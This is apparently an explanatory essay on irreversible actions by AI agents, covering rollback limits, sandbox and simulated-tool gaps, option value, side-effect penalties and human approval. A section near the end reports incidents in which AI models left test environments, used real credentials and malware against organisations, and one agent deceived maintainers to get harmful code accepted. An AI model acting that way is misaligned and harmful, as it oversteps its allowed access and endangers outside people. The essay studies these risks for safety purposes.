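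Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, but Waghmare and Sufi class any message meant for outsiders as irreversible because nobody can make the reader forget it. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but not if it contained another customer's address. The class therefore depends on the content of the message, and a rule based only on the tool's name will misclassify some emails.

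Zhai and colleagues describe idempotent actions as those that leave the world unchanged, but their formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same result as doing it once. Deleting a record satisfies that formula, so a developer who relied on the formula could put a permanent deletion in the safest class.

Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Of the 203 tools that have any effect, their draft labels mark 115 as irreversible. This count doesn't measure how often agents take irreversible actions. The labels are also uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe.

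### Why restoring the database is not enough

Suppose the agent closes the wrong account at 10:00 and emails the customer a minute later. At noon the owner notices and restores the backup from 9:59. The account is open again, but the email is still in the customer's inbox, and she may already have disputed a charge with her bank. Restoring the backup also erases every order that other customers have placed since 9:59.

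According to Waghmare and Sufi, a state can be restored exactly only if somebody recorded it in full, the person or program responsible can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. For the closed account, the backup meets the first two requirements, but the third is no longer met once the customer reads the email.

Their experiments show that undoing an agent's action can destroy later work. In one test, an agent edited a file, and then somebody else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. Merging removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, the merging program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row somebody had since added. The database then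 looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to probe particular claims, so the results don't show how often undoing fails in practice.

Restoring the agent's own memory can also lead it to repeat an irreversible action. Zhai and colleagues distinguish what the agent knows, which a developer can always roll back by cutting its transcript, from the state of the world. If the developer cuts the transcript to a point before the email, the agent has no record of sending it and may send it again. Repeating a refund would pay the customer twice. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that logs irreversible effects to prevent such repeats.

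A backup can't restore the customer's trust. She has learned that the company can lock her out by mistake, and she may take her next order elsewhere. The owner can apologise and offer a voucher, but only her later behaviour will show whether that was enough.

### What a sandbox leaves out

A *sandbox* is a copy or imitation of an environment, built so that actions inside it have no outside effect. The owner could test the agent on a copy of the customer database with email switched off. The test would show any orders cancelled by closing an account, but not that a customer's elderly father orders his groceries through the account, because the database doesn't record that.

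Most tests also end when the agent finishes its task, so their scores miss effects that appear later. A customer may dispute a charge six weeks later, or a tax inspector may ask for a deleted invoice after three years. With email switched off, nobody outside the test reads the agent's messages, so a message that reveals another customer's address has no consequences there. It lowers the score only if the grader checks for such disclosures.

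Simulations, like the re-runs of logged conversations, can also miss losses that are rare but large enough to matter. If one deletion in 10,000 causes a loss of 500,000, the expected loss is 50 per deletion, but 1,000 simulated deletions will probably include no such case.

Scoring can hide harm even when it occurs inside the sandbox. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a test in which an agent has to change a database and the grader checks only the final state. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked it. The paper also cites research on graders for web agents, which give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. These tests therefore reward guessing, which is most dangerous when the action is permanent.

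### Imitation tools and their accuracy

Many sandboxes replace real tools with imitations that accept a command and return an invented result. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) presented an early example, ToolEmu, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*. A language model simulates the tools, so researchers can set up a dangerous situation without writing software for it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian report that ToolEmu covered 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases, and that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. Ruan and colleagues had people check the failures ToolEmu identified, and 68.8% could really happen. That check can't reveal failures that ToolEmu missed, which matter more to an owner deciding whether to allow a permanent action.

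*Gecko* (2026) tests whether simulated tools return results good enough for a language model to judge if a task succeeded. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. It recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases, so it passed one failed run in eight.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, with 50 recorded uses of the real tools, half of them failures. A simulator built from the documentation alone produced generic error messages. Another, built after exploring how the real tools behaved, gave responses roughly three times as similar to the real ones. For each comparison, the researchers worked out the real tool's starting state and loaded it into the simulator. This makes the comparison fair, but an owner testing a new agent may not know the relevant state.

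A simulator can also replay real results. *Firefly* (2026) stores the outputs of real tools and searches for a stored request similar to the agent's new one. In its tests, 78.9% of the responses that reached the agent were exact copies of real outputs. If all the similar stored requests differ in meaning from the new one, the simulator returns an error. This avoids inventing facts, but it brings back the problem of missing support. If nobody has ever closed an account, a request to close one returns an error, and the test stops at the action the owner wanted to study.

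The software around the tools can also change what the agent does. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), one model used tools in 61% of runs under the main test software and in 93.5% when it could call them through its own built-in format. So an agent could look harmless in a sandbox because the software usually kept it from calling the delete command.

Even a perfect simulator of a tool reproduces only the tool's responses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) grades simulated responses on their format, verifiable facts, consistency with earlier steps and completeness. A response of "account closed" could score full marks on all four, but it doesn't show what the customer does next.

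### A deletion that looks like a gain

Suppose the agent can delete a customer's old records, which saves 10 in storage and administration. With probability 0.1, somebody will need the records later, and their absence will then cost 200. The need appears after several months, but the simulation covers one week. Every simulated deletion therefore scores +10, and a million runs would give the same average as one. The true expected value is

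10 − 0.1 × 200 = −10.

Keeping the records permanently is worth 0, which is better than deleting them now. Waiting to learn whether anyone needs them is better still. There is a 90% chance that nobody does, in which case the owner deletes them and saves 10. Otherwise, the owner keeps them and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 10 = 9, before subtracting any loss from the delay.

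Waiting can have an advantage even when deletion is a good bet. The table varies the probability that someone will need the records. Its last column compares waiting with the better of the two immediate choices, deleting now or keeping the records for good.

| Probability of need | Delete now | Wait, then decide | Most that waiting may cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 3% | 4 | 9.7 | 5.7 |
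| 5% | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 10% | −10 | 9 | 9 |

At 3%, deleting now has a positive expected value, yet the owner should still wait if waiting costs less than 5.7.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) makes this argument about building on wild land. People can still build next year on land they leave wild this year, but they can't turn a built-up valley back into wilderness. If they will know more next year about what the land is worth, building now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher showed that this lowers the value of building now even for someone who cares only about the average outcome. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *option value*, and Arrow and Fisher's particular version of it *quasi-option value*.

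Waiting has this value only if the owner learns something in the meantime. For the records, once the deadline for disputing a charge passes, the owner will know that no dispute is coming. Waiting may teach the owner nothing about account closures, because the agent never closes an account. That information has to come from a small trial, and the owner has to weigh its value against the harm the trial could do.

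### Measuring side effects against a baseline

Some researchers have tried to build caution about permanent changes into the agent's score. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty when an action makes other states harder to reach. Let R(s; x) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from state s to state x and γ is a number slightly below 1. If there is no way to get there, R is 0. The penalty for being in state s is

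d(s) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 ),

where |S| is the number of possible states and b is the *baseline*, the state used for comparison.

Suppose the records can be live, archived or deleted. The agent can move them between live and archived in one step, and can delete them from either state, but it cannot restore deleted records. With γ = 0.9 and live records as the baseline, the penalty for archiving is (1 − 0.9) / 3, or about 0.03. The penalty for deleting is (1 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.63, because the agent can no longer reach two of the three states. The agent can therefore distinguish the two actions without predicting who will need the records. But the formula weights every state equally, so losing an old advertising log gets the same penalty as losing the only copy of a contract if each loss makes the same number of states unreachable.

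The baseline also changes the agent's incentives. Suppose a privacy law requires the company to delete the records tonight, and a scheduled program will do it. If the baseline is the state at the start of the task, the agent incurs the penalty when the program runs, so it has a reason to block the deletion.

The baseline could instead be the state that would exist if the agent had never acted. The scheduled deletion then carries no penalty. But suppose a faulty program is about to delete records that the company needs, and the owner asks the agent to stop it. The records are gone in the baseline, and live records take one step to delete, so the formula gives a penalty of (1 − 0.9) / 3, or about 0.03, for every step that they survive. Once the agent has collected its reward for saving the records, it can avoid further penalties by deleting them.

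Krakovna and colleagues' *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the records live, so the agent has no penalty to avoid. This baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent sets a timer to delete the records at midnight, the records are still intact when the comparison is made. Detecting the deletion requires a model that predicts what will happen up to midnight, both with and without the timer.

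Chen uses a different baseline, a *safe default* that serves the same purpose with less commitment. Saving a draft is the default for sending an email, and logging a proposed deletion is the default for deleting. The contract fixes the default in advance, so that an operator can't pick a terrible alternative to make the action look cheap. The charge for an action is

charge = ρ(loss after the action) − ρ(loss after the safe default),

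where ρ turns uncertain losses into a single number. If ρ is the average and logging the proposal causes no loss, the charge for deleting the records is 20, which exceeds the saving of 10.

Chen's reference choice for ρ gives more weight to severe losses:

ρ(L) = (1/λ) · log E[ exp(λL) ].

With λ = 0.01, the charge rises to about 49. Chen proposes letting an agent act only while the charges fit within a budget, and proves that the total stays within it with high probability if the estimated charges are reliable upper limits. The charges have to be estimated with a simulator, a causal model, or off-policy evaluation from logs, so the estimates share the weaknesses of those methods.

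### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of those runs, which affected three organisations.

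Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. The models obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact. In another run, the model's malware ran on 15 real systems, and the model gained access to a security company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, a model compromised another company's application. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything.

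Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that supplied the test environment. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One model stopped after concluding that its target was real, while the oldest of the three continued in all four of its runs. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison of models.

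The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident later the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity task with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

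In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. It also reports that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on a person's vigilance. A less careful maintainer could have accepted the same code.

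These reports show that such actions can happen, but not how often they would happen elsewhere. Dividing incidents by runs gives about 1 in 23,500 for Anthropic's review and 1 in 12 for AISI's task. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000 because Anthropic's total covers many kinds of tests, while AISI's covers one difficult task that, in some runs, wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules.

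The runs were also not independent, because later agents at AISI found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left online. Both organisations had removed safeguards that the public versions of the models have, and Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its incidents. Incident counts also include only what reviewers detect, at organisations that choose to look.

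Re-running a logged situation can answer the narrower question of how a model behaves once it is in that situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, a press account of a follow-up study, that Anthropic restarted the AISI case from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the new runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This is evidence of a real difference between the models in that situation, but it doesn't show how often a model would get into it. If one task in 10,000 led there, an 83% rate would mean about one attack in 12,000 tasks.

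### Learning before committing

A preview shows the owner what the agent is about to do. It could list the 20 accounts that the agent plans to close, and an employee might notice that one belongs to a major client. A preview can also show what can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design, for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, that shows which steps a rollback would restore and marks the effects it can't automatically compensate for, so users don't think an "undo" button will recall a payment. But a preview can list only effects that the software has data on, so it would not show the effect on the customer's father and his groceries.

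Human confirmation helps only if the person notices the problem. In the deletion example, suppose a reviewer approves every harmless deletion and stops a share c of those that would cause a loss. The expected value is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (1 − c) × (10 − 200) = 9 − 19 × (1 − c).

If a reviewer catches half of the bad deletions, the owner ends up with −0.5, which is worse than never deleting anything. The reviewer has to catch at least 53% to break even, which may be unrealistic if the need for the records depends on a dispute that hasn't started.

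Frequent requests for approval also use up people's attention. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded attack-free runs and counted how often different rules would have triggered a request for approval. They also looked at 29 successful attacks in which they could identify a harmful action.

| Rule for asking | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Harmful actions covered, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Only before severe actions | 1,087 | 9 |
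| Based on whether the action reads or writes data | 1,895 | 18 |
| Based on reversibility, and on whether data could leave after the agent has read it | 1,904 | 29 |

The last rule covers 11 more harmful actions than the second, with nine more approval requests. All of that gain comes from treating web visits as a possible way for data to leak. The rule would also have interrupted 651 of the 770 ordinary runs that originally succeeded. Nobody answered the requests in these replays, so the study can't show whether people would have refused the harmful actions or approved them out of habit.

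Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose an automatic guard that pauses an agent only when it lacks a required detail, can't confirm the current state, or has no explicit permission for the step. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, enforced pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions, with 75–92% usability in authorised scenarios. Such a guard can stop a deletion that nobody has approved, but it would allow one that the owner has approved with every detail in place, even if somebody will need the records next year.

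The owner can also change the action so that it stays reversible for longer. Suppose the agent hides the records for 90 days before deleting them, and 80% of the needs for them arise in that time. Two cases in 100 still end in a loss, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 190 = 5.2, minus the cost of keeping the records for 90 days. Before that cost, this is more than half the value of waiting until the need is known.

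In a *staged release*, the new agent first handles a small share of real cases. Suppose there are 10,000 sets of old records, and deleting them all has an expected value of −100,000. Deleting only 100 sets in a first stage has an expected value of −1,000. Unlike a sandbox, the first stage involves real customers and real consequences. But, as with the trial closures, even one loss may be too many, and the stage has to last long enough for losses to appear. If the owner reviews the results after a month but the deleted records aren't needed until several months later, the first stage will show a gain of 1,000, and the owner will delete the other 9,900.
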